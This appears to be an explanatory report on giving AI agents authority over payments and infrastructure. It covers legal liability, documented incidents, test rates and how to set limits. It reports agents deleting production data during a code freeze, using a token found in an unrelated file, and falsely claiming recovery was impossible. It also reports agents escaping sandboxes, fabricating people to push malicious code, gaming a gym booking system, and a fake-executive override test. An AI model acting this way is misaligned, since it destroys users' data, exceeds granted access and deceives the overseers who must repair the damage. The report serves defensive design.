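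Payment providers generally have to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Courts and regulators have not yet decided whether sharing a password with an agent is gross negligence.

Britain also requires payment providers to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, in most cases and up to £85,000. The provider that received the money pays half. Freshfields thinks regulators might treat fraud against agents the same way. Under that approach, if hidden text on a website led a customer's agent to send £10,000 to a criminal, she would get her money back and each provider would pay £5,000. Under the American banks' new terms, the same customer would probably have to argue with her bank.

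Lawyers have drawn this analogy, but it is not a rule, and it might not cover a mistake that involves no fraudster, such as an agent paying the right electricity company ten times too much.

The Consumer Duty requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers. Freshfields asks whether it obliges banks to accommodate agents if their customers want them. The regulator has also criticised weak fraud checks as a foreseeable harm, and it may take a similar view of banks that fail to adapt those checks to agents. Adapting them will be hard because many payments in quick succession are a classic sign of a compromised account but also normal behaviour for an agent.

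### What remains unsettled

The law is much less clear about claims between a user and the company that provides her agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, based on the user's instructions, how the agent interpreted them and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times, but she could reasonably argue that her instructions implied a usable ticket. A provider can reduce such disputes by asking users to confirm the details before each purchase, though Goodwin concedes that this makes the product less attractive.

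American regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to The Paypers. Officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises software to make transactions for her and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives have brought up the growth of such transactions with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment.

A separate rule on open banking, which would govern how customers share account data with other companies, is also unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in October 2024, a court blocked its enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. The bureau has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. If AI agents can qualify, banks would have a reason to give them their own connection and permissions,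 and customers would have less reason to hand over their passwords.

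## Reported errors in servers, databases and online services

Programmers who run software on rented servers often let an agent run commands in the same tools they use. They usually try out changes in a separate copy of the production environment, called staging or development. In three of the four best-documented errors by such agents, the agent, its user or both were wrong about what separated production from everything else.

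### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent, which builds apps from plain-language requests. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran some queries, got empty results, and then ran commands that destroyed the data. Replit then gave each app a single database for both development and live use, and the agent could already write to it without finding a credential. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and SaaStr concluded that nobody could have enforced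 a real freeze within Replit's design.

Afterwards the agent falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack quoted Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes, and LatestLY reproduced a post in which Lemkin said the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he ran the rollback himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began to separate development databases from production ones.

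### Kiro: 13 hours at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers allowed Kiro, the company's coding agent, to make certain changes to a system that customers used, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, a spokesperson told The Stack, and Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user changes that setting. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Its public reply doesn't describe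 the task the engineers gave Kiro.

Amazon also disputes the report of a second incident. Its first response, in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, attributed "both instances" to user error and added that the second had not affected a customer-facing cloud service. A day after the report, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". The two statements are compatible if the second incident happened in another part of Amazon, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

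### DataTalks.Club: a missing file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. His March 2026 account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a deletion on the night of 26 February. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud, where he already kept the course platform.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which records everything it has built. The deletion happened in four steps:

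1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. While it worked, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the file, which listed the real course platform, and it replaced the current one.
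4. The agent could not finish deleting the duplicates one by one, so it announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, as a cleaner and simpler method. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it.

Terraform then deleted everything listed in the state file, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

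Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. But that mistake by itself only produced duplicates, and the real platform was safe until the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev blames himself. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He told Rootly that he finds this a bit embarrassing because he also teaches Terraform.

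### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task.

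Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. A single request removed the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

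His first post gave the impression that the company had lost three months of data, but on 27 April he wrote that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the customer had all its data back.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds that already existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. He also acknowledged that someone who deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while a request sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to both.

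When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and can fit it to the question. The same is true of the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked.

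One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway instead, which went against the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. People who write rules like this have to foresee every other way to cause the same damage.

### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argues that the Kiro interruption could have happened with any tool, or by hand. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but one who knew that customers were using it would usually have repaired it in place or built the replacement before removing the original. A person would most likely cause the same interruption by mistaking production for a test copy, which engineers routinely delete and rebuild. According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose deletion as the best course.

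The permissions were also broader than expected. An agent can discover extra permissions by trying a command, whereas people seldom use ones they don't know they have. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures on mistakes made with or without them.

A person could easily have made Grigorev's mistake, since he knew Terraform well, watched the agent work and agreed with its plan. But very few programmers would search unrelated files for a token so they could delete a storage volume over a mismatched password. An employee warned eleven times not to touch anything would probably have reported the empty results and waited.

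Amazon's explanation is therefore more convincing as advice on what to fix than as an account of the cause. A narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether an engineer or an agent attempted it, and Amazon can change a role much faster than it can improve an agent's judgement. But the explanation also undermines the common practice of treating AI tools as an extension of the operator, which employees told the Financial Times Amazon did. If an agent is more likely than an engineer to use permissions it doesn't need, a role that is safe enough for the engineer may be too broad for the agent.

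### A stranger on a gym's waiting list

In August 2026 an Australian asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. After ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate explained that the assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

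The directorate did not explain how the assistant did this, but the booking system evidently accepted reservations that broke the gym's time limit. People who book through an ordinary web page may never discover that such a limit is enforced only by leaving out a button, but an agent that sends requests directly can discover it quickly. The directorate advises online services to expect agents to find weaknesses quickly, and to check their software for such weaknesses.

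Unlike Lemkin and Grigorev, the person who lost their place in the class had not chosen to use an agent and could not have supervised it. The user's instructions did not rule this out, because few people would think to add "without removing anyone else" to a request for a gym class.

### Five causes

These incidents had more than one cause each, and some causes recur.

| Cause | Incidents | What happened |
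|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the environment | Replit, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS | Development and live data shared one database; a state file listed the real platform instead of the duplicates; the agent assumed that a deletion would stay within staging |
| Use of a credential found by chance | PocketOS | The agent used a token made for web domains |
| A broad goal pursued past its intent | Kiro, PocketOS, the gym | The agent replaced a whole environment, deleted storage to fix a mismatch, or removed another customer |
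| Instructions ignored | Replit, PocketOS in part | The agent changed data during a freeze, or broke the purpose of a rule |
| False report afterwards | Replit | The agent told the user that recovery was impossible |

Of these errors, wrong beliefs are the hardest to catch by asking a person, because the person may share them. Like their agents, Lemkin thought the live data was separate, and Grigorev thought that "destroy" would remove only duplicates. If asked for approval, each would have seen an action that looked reasonable. Ordinary software could have exposed both mistakes, for example by listing the databases that a command was about to delete.

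A credential that an agent finds is dangerous because it can extend the agent's authority far beyond what anyone intended. Crane's team had decided what the agent should work on, but the agent could use any token it could read. Checking files for old tokens before connecting an agent is tedious, but it addresses this cause directly.

An agent can pursue a goal too far without making a factual mistake. The gym assistant may have understood what it was doing. The directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. The same problem arises with money in OpenAI's example, where an invoice agent renews a lapsing subscription without being asked.

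A false report from an agent can make any other error worse. Because of one, Lemkin might have given up on data that he could recover in full. Claude, by contrast, told Grigorev plainly that it had deleted his database, and he went straight to Amazon for help. In the network tests, some agents declared faulty networks finished, a milder form of the same danger. After a serious error, the people in charge should check backups and logs themselves, whatever the agent tells them.

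### Two measured rates

Two tests from 2026 counted attempts as well as errors, although both placed agents under unusual pressure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to break into a simulated network. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

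| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but this is misleading because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. It tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. Counting runs instead gives 8% overall and 21% for Mythos 5. These percentages are also imperfect because the runs weren't entirely separate attempts. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

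The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the task's scope even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. An administrator might care more that the unauthorised actions began on 25 July and the institute's security team noticed them on 28 July, when unusual traffic left a test system.

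In a test that more closely resembles the PocketOS case, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, across more than 1,800 scenarios.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
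|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In most of the scenarios, a model could succeed only by escaping. Ordinary work seldom requires that, so the rate per ordinary task is probably much lower than 3.1%. But a busy agent meets many obstacles. If the 3.1% rate applied each time an agent lacked a permission it needed, the agent would use an outside credential about three times in 100 such cases.

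The true rate could also be higher than the test suggests. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is still large, and it shows that a measured rate applies only to the version tested. A company therefore has to test its agent again after its supplier changes the model, even if the new version will probably do better.

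Neither test measured how often agents accidentally delete something during routine work, which most of the companies in these incidents would have wanted to know.

### Why incident lists cannot give a rate

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, but these lists can't show how often agents make errors, because they don't include the number of tasks agents carried out and no one else has published it. Ten databases deleted by agents in a year, for example, would be a rate of one deletion per 100,000 administrative tasks if agents carried out a million tasks in that time, and one per 100 million if they carried out a billion.

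Counts of incidents are unreliable too. Crane and Lemkin, who run businesses with an audience, wrote publicly about their losses, but a large company has strong reasons not to. The public learned of the Kiro interruption only after employees talked to a newspaper. Incident lists can also preserve an early version of events. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary, while the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page notes that Railway helped recover the data.

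People also disagree about which incidents involve AI, as they did in November 2026. On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world for more than 24 hours. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for over four hours. JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble with their accounts the following Monday. Nickelsburg reported in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI* that rumours online linked the Microsoft outage to the company's growing reliance on AI and to its layoffs.

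Investigators found other causes for two of the year's largest outages, which early rumours had blamed on AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect, introduced in July, that surfaced when extra traffic reached its gateway servers while about 14% of their capacity was out of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*. The FAA blamed excessive data traffic that overwhelmed old equipment while a contractor was installing a router, and its administrator reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

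The denials also deserve some caution, because Microsoft's report was preliminary and the FAA was still looking for the root cause. In Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, Bri Frost of the cybersecurity company Cloud Range says that companies usually rule out an attack before the investigation is complete.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Specialists cited in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, pointed out that AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, which raises the risk of mistakes during hurried maintenance. If an engineer breaks a server while installing a patch for a flaw that an AI found, lists of AI incidents might differ on whether to count it. The error would not be evidence about giving agents administrative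 control, because a person made the change.

Rob Karas of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, compared outages that week with the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase, MeriTalk reported, so the impression that everything was failing at once was largely wrong. He could make the comparison because his team also had counts for ordinary weeks. A company can do the same for its own agent by recording every change the agent makes, including those that go well, and checking a random sample for unreported errors.

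## Choosing which actions to delegate

A company can use the record of its agent's changes to help decide what the agent may do next. It should decide this separately for each action, since a job such as handling invoices includes both harmless and dangerous actions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same point about security testing. An agent might reasonably attack an isolated copy of a system on its own but need a person's approval for each live target.

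### Five questions for each action

The list of actions should come from the credentials an agent can reach, not from its job description. PocketOS never meant its agent to delete storage, but a token the agent found allowed it to. For each action on the list, the company asks five questions:

1. Can someone undo it, and how quickly? A firewall rule is easier to reverse than a bank transfer.
2. How large is the worst loss? This includes whatever the action makes possible later. Adding a payee costs nothing in itself, but it can misdirect every later payment.
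3. Whom else does it affect? The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had never agreed to deal with an agent.
4. How much does delay cost? Containing an attack is urgent, but paying an invoice seldom is.
5. How soon would someone notice an error? An exposed database may go unnoticed for much longer than a wrong lockout.

For an invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Undoing it | Worst loss | Others affected | Cost of a day's delay | When an error shows | Level of authority |
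|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Match it again | Minutes of staff time | Nobody | None | At payment | Act alone within limits |
| Pay a known supplier up to $500 | Ask for a refund | $500 per payment | The supplier | Usually none | At the monthly accounts check | Act alone within limits |
| Pay a known supplier more than $500 | Ask for a refund | The whole sum | The supplier | Usually none | At the monthly accounts check | Act after approval |
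| Add a payee | Remove it, if no payment has gone out | Every later payment to it | The supplier waiting for the money | Little | When the real supplier complains | Propose |
| Agree to new contract terms | Rarely possible | The cost of the contract | The supplier | Little | At the next bill | Propose |

Ghanem, a cybersecurity researcher, gives reversibility the most weight, because an error that someone can undo does limited harm. Ghanem would let an agent block an address by itself if the block expires automatically. The agent would need approval to isolate a production machine unless the company has tested automatic restoration. Only people could disable a security control or widen the agent's limits. The rule about limits matters most, because an agent that could widen its own limits could get around them.

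Human approval can be too slow to be an option. If a competent person needs ten minutes to review a proposed isolation and the attacker needs five to spread, the company has to let the agent act alone or not automate the action. Ghanem also asks whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. Such influence changes the chance of an error rather than the harm an error does, so an error rate measured on honest invoices doesn't predict the error rate on forged ones.

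It will sometimes be unclear whether an action falls within the authority an agent has been given. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act inside a set boundary, ask at the boundary, and escalate or do nothing outside it. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell these cases apart, using pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. It also separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. An agent that doesn't know which of two similarly named suppliers to pay needs a manager to identify the right one, not just approve the payment.

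An agent that asks for approval at sensible times is useful, but the company shouldn't depend on it to do so. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

### What an action is worth on average

If the answers don't settle the matter, a rough calculation helps:

net gain per action = labour saved + value of acting sooner − (extra chance of error × average loss)

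The extra chance of error is the agent's error rate minus that of whoever does the job now. If clerks get 1% of payments wrong and the agent gets 1.5% wrong, the extra chance is 0.5 percentage points. If the agent is more accurate than the clerks, the figure is negative and adds to the gain. The average loss is what an error costs on average after refunds and repairs.

These three examples use invented figures:

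| Action | Labour saved and value of acting sooner | Expected loss from errors | Net gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a workstation | 99% × $500 = $495 | 1% × $300 = $3 | $492 |
| Paying a small invoice | $4 | 0.5% × $150 = $0.75 | $3.25 |
| Deleting a storage volume | $20 | 0.01% × $2 million = $200 | −$180 |

Of every 100 isolations, 99 stop an attack sooner than an analyst would have and one cuts off a healthy workstation, for a total gain to the company of $49,200. The company would break even if only 37.5% of the isolations were right. At 99% precision, the gain disappears once a wrong isolation costs $49,500. Wrongly isolating a hospital's login server could easily cost that much, although stopping a real attack there would also be worth more.

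The gain on invoices comes entirely from saved labour. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month would gain $3,250, or $1,250 if somebody spends $2 worth of time checking each payment. The calculation can also help set a payment cap. If delegation raises the chance of error by 0.5 percentage points, the company breaks even when the average loss per error reaches $800.

The company would gain from letting the agent delete storage volumes only if the agent made fewer than one error in 100,000 deletions. Making deletions reversible is easier than finding an agent that reliable. If the hosting company keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, someone can reverse most errors. If that cut the average loss per error to $2,000, the expected loss per deletion would be 20 cents and the company would gain $19.80 per deletion.

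### Losses the owner could not survive

The average outcome is a good guide for a company that can absorb its losses. Suppose a better agent wrongly deletes a volume once in 200,000 deletions. The expected loss is now $10, so the formula gives a gain of $10 per deletion. Over several years and 20,000 deletions, the company would save $400,000 in labour but have a nearly 10% chance of losing $2 million at least once.

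A company with only $1 million would face an almost one in ten chance of going bankrupt, and the savings it would have made otherwise could not rescue it. The $2 million figure also leaves out everything the company would have earned afterwards. If one error could end the business or do harm that money cannot repair, the agent should not be able to complete the action, regardless of the average outcome. It can still prepare the deletion for a person to carry out.

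Small actions can add up to a large loss if nobody notices the errors. Even with a $500 cap on each payment, an agent that makes 50 payments a day and goes unchecked for 20 working days could send $500,000 to the wrong place. The largest possible loss is the maximum loss per action multiplied by the number of actions the agent can complete before someone notices. A company can reduce it by checking payments daily instead of monthly.

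### How errors add up

The formula treats each action separately, but many jobs need several actions to go right. The best agent in the network tests passed 85.2% of its tasks. If a job consists of ten such tasks and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.852¹⁰, or about 20%. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent would need to succeed about 99% of the time on each task.

In practice, one misunderstanding can spoil several changes, which raises the chance that all ten succeed but makes the bad runs worse.

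Checking after each change helps a lot. Suppose an independent test catches every failure, the system rolls the change back, and the agent gets one more try with the same 85.2% chance of success. Each change then has a 97.8% chance of succeeding, and all ten succeed about 80% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because an agent that misread the request once may well misread it again.

Even a low error rate adds up when an agent works unattended. Taneja and Weber calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) that an agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 actions. They advise a company with a limit on errors per quarter to use that limit to calculate the error rate it can allow per action.

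### How much testing a safety claim needs

The formula depends on the error rate, and low error rates are hard to establish. If an agent's true error rate is *r*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually consider a rate ruled out when this chance is below 5%. The highest rate not ruled out is then roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, for example, the true error rate may still be about 1%.

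| Clean trials in a row | Error rate that may remain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Taneja and Weber, who work at a company that makes software for controlling agents, use the first row to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. They point out that 25.9% is not the chance that the eleventh action fails, which is about 8% if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Ten trials are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. They acknowledge that their own product still uses ten as its default.

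Published tests can also miss rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would get through a well-known test of 313 prompts without a failure 73.1% of the time.

The storage example assumed an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 error-free deletions to support. Showing that the agent had reached the break-even rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000. Few companies delete that many volumes, and trials in a test environment count only if the test volumes resemble the real ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests a partial solution, which is to prove most cases safe and test the rest. Suppose the storage system refuses to delete any volume that a program has used in the past month, and this makes 99% of the agent's possible deletions safe. An error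 rate below 1% on the remaining cases would then keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. Supporting that would take 300 error-free trials, all drawn from the remaining cases, which are the hard ones.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. An agent that has paid the same cleaning contractor 600 times has provided much less evidence than one that has paid 600 different suppliers. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the numbers in the table as minimums.

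### Promotion on evidence

A company can move each action up one level at a time, starting with reading. It needs little evidence to let an agent propose changes, because a bad draft wastes only a reviewer's time. Before letting the agent act after approval, the company should check that the system carries out exactly what the approver saw. Letting the agent act alone requires the most evidence, and the amount depends on the error rate the company will tolerate.

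A company that tolerates an error rate of 0.5% on small invoices needs to see an agent make about 600 correct payments in a row before delegating them, which takes less than three weeks at 1,000 invoices a month. For isolating workstations, it might tolerate one wrong isolation in five and need only 14 correct trials in a row. But a small company may not see 14 attacks in several years, so it would have to rely on recorded attacks or its supplier's figures. Deleting storage volumes would never qualify for delegation unless the company changed the action.

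Taneja and Weber propose counting approvals in a row and starting again from zero after each rejection. This method is simple, but an agent can pass by luck if it tries for long enough. By their own formula, an agent that errs one time in 20 would reach 59 clean approvals in a row, and be allowed to act alone, after about 392 approval requests on average. It is safer to fix the number of trials beforehand and count every error. If the company allows one error, it needs 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same claim that the error rate is below 5%.

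An approval record also partly measures the wrong thing. Taneja and Weber warn that it reflects the error rate under human review, while the company needs to know the rate without review. They know of no way to work that out from the record alone. A reviewer who has stopped reading will approve the errors too, and they will be recorded as successes. Someone should therefore redo a random sample of the work without seeing what the agent did.

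Trust should not carry over from easy cases to hard ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Some actions should never be promoted to greater autonomy. Taneja and Weber rule out promotion for 13 of their 33 types of action, including reading credentials, changing permissions and running programs fetched from the internet, because a clean record doesn't make these actions reversible.

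### What should cause demotion

An ordinary error isn't always a reason to take away an agent's authority. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a month with an error rate of 0.5%, the company should expect about five wrong payments a month. More than ten would happen by chance in roughly one month out of 70, so eleven would be a sensible point at which to require approval again.

Other events should cause demotion at once, even if they do no damage:

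- The agent uses a credential nobody gave it, or works around a refusal.
- It reports success when the action failed.
- A single error costs more than the worst loss the company wrote down.
- The supplier changes the model, which makes the old record out of date.

Authority can also drop temporarily when information is missing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should narrow when it has less evidence for its decisions. If the purchase-order system is down, for example, the invoice agent can keep proposing payments but should stop making them, because it has nothing to check them against.

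People often resist lowering an agent's level of delegation because it looks like an admission of failure. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with agents, observes that organisations under pressure to be productive keep raising that level. It recommends treating reductions as routine and keeping a register of delegated tasks that records each task's level, the reason for that level and the task's record so far. A manager who inherits an agent can then check whether anyone decided to let it pay suppliers on its own.

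### Where published advice leaves the choice open

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework by Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to check and whether it can be undone. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine, reversible tasks, but for high-stakes ones it receives permission only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. The framework also caps transactions for agents with little track record and automatically cancels an agent's permissions if its reputation drops suddenly.

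The framework also usefully recommends splitting tasks that are hard to judge until someone or something can check each part. For example, "sort out the supplier dispute" is too vague to check, but it could be split into checkable tasks such as "list the invoices that the supplier says are unpaid."

Tomašev and colleagues don't say how serious a task must be to count as high-stakes, or how large a cap an agent should get for a record of a given length. They leave human oversight to the rules of the institutions concerned. The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it, so a company that adopts the framework still has to find out whether it works.

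The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published shorter, less specific advice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for that test. The agency still encourages organisations to use agents for cyber defence, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. It says autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", with approval points for higher-risk activities.

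The advice does not list lower-risk actions or give a measure of sufficient confidence. One security team could read it as allowing an agent to isolate laptops at night, and another as requiring an analyst's approval each time. The agency addresses everyone from small businesses to government departments, so a single list is unlikely to suit them all.

Taneja and Weber regard the tolerated error rate as the organisation's choice, since a two-person startup and a regulated bank can reasonably choose different rates. Whoever is responsible for the agent should write down that rate and the largest acceptable loss before the trial begins, because once the results are in, it is tempting to choose a threshold the agent has already met.

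## Limiting what an agent can do

Once a company has written down the largest loss it will accept, it needs limits that keep the agent within it. Take an agent that pays invoices and updates supplier records. The company has to settle which identity the agent uses, which tools it can see, which calls it may make, which amounts and targets it may name, what data comes back, and what it may pass to other agents. Its permissions might look like this:

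| Limit | What the invoice agent has |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, with a named finance manager as owner |
| Visible tools | Read an invoice, an order or a supplier record; update a supplier's contact details; propose new bank details; pay an invoice |
| Calls | Pay only an invoice that matches an order and that nobody has paid; read a record before updating it |
| Amounts and targets | Up to $500 per payment and $2,000 in any 24 hours, to the account on file; anything beyond that waits for a manager |
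| Data returned | Only suppliers with open orders; bank account numbers cut to the last four digits |
| Passing on work | May give another agent an invoice to read, but not the power to pay or to change records |

Anything that is not on the list is forbidden. The agent has no tool for adding a payee, sending email or changing these limits.

### Why the instructions are the wrong place

Pasting the table into the agent's instructions would be quicker. Uppala (2026) tested that approach in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

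In Uppala's tests, three models that could see all the tools and had no guidance chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the instructions listed the allowed tools and banned the rest, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. When separate software removed the forbidden tools from the list and checked each call again, the rate was necessarily zero.

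These are small models, and Uppala made them choose a tool every time, so the first two sets of figures are probably too high for a current agent that can decline to use one. But an attacker can keep trying until an instruction fails, so even an instruction that rarely fails is a poor defence.

It is also hard to notice when an agent has broken its instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes tests of an agent on simulated airline customer service. The agent's instructions contained the airline's policy, but the booking system carried out any correctly formatted request. In 78% of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, the final records were wrong although no tool had returned an error.

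Adding four checks that read the booking database and blocked changes that broke the policy raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the agent could try something else after a change was blocked. Nearly all the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked one. Extra checks brought no gain in a shop simulation whose tools already blocked forbidden changes.

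In one airline task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The check looked up the booking and ignored what the customer said. An invoice agent needs the same protection against emailed claims that the manager has already approved a payment. The payment system should accept only approvals it has recorded itself.

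Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model can take the task into account but has no effect if the agent reaches the bank by another route. A check at the bank covers every payment, but the bank sees only a valid token and a request. OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For invoices it makes sense to do both, with the company's software comparing the invoice with the order and the bank enforcing the cap and the list of payees. A check inside the coding tool PocketOS used might well have missed the deletion, because the agent used a token it had found elsewhere. A limit that consists only of a missing button, as the gym's apparently did, doesn't restrict an agent.

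### From the identity to the call

The other limits depend on the agent having its own identity, since an agent using someone else's login also gets that person's permissions. Its identity can stay the same while its permissions change from one invoice to the next. The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task, and advises cloud platforms to tie credentials to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief who copies a credential can't use it elsewhere.

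*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of tools an agent can see as its standing authority. That set can grow without anyone choosing to expand it. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change data, and recommends blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them.

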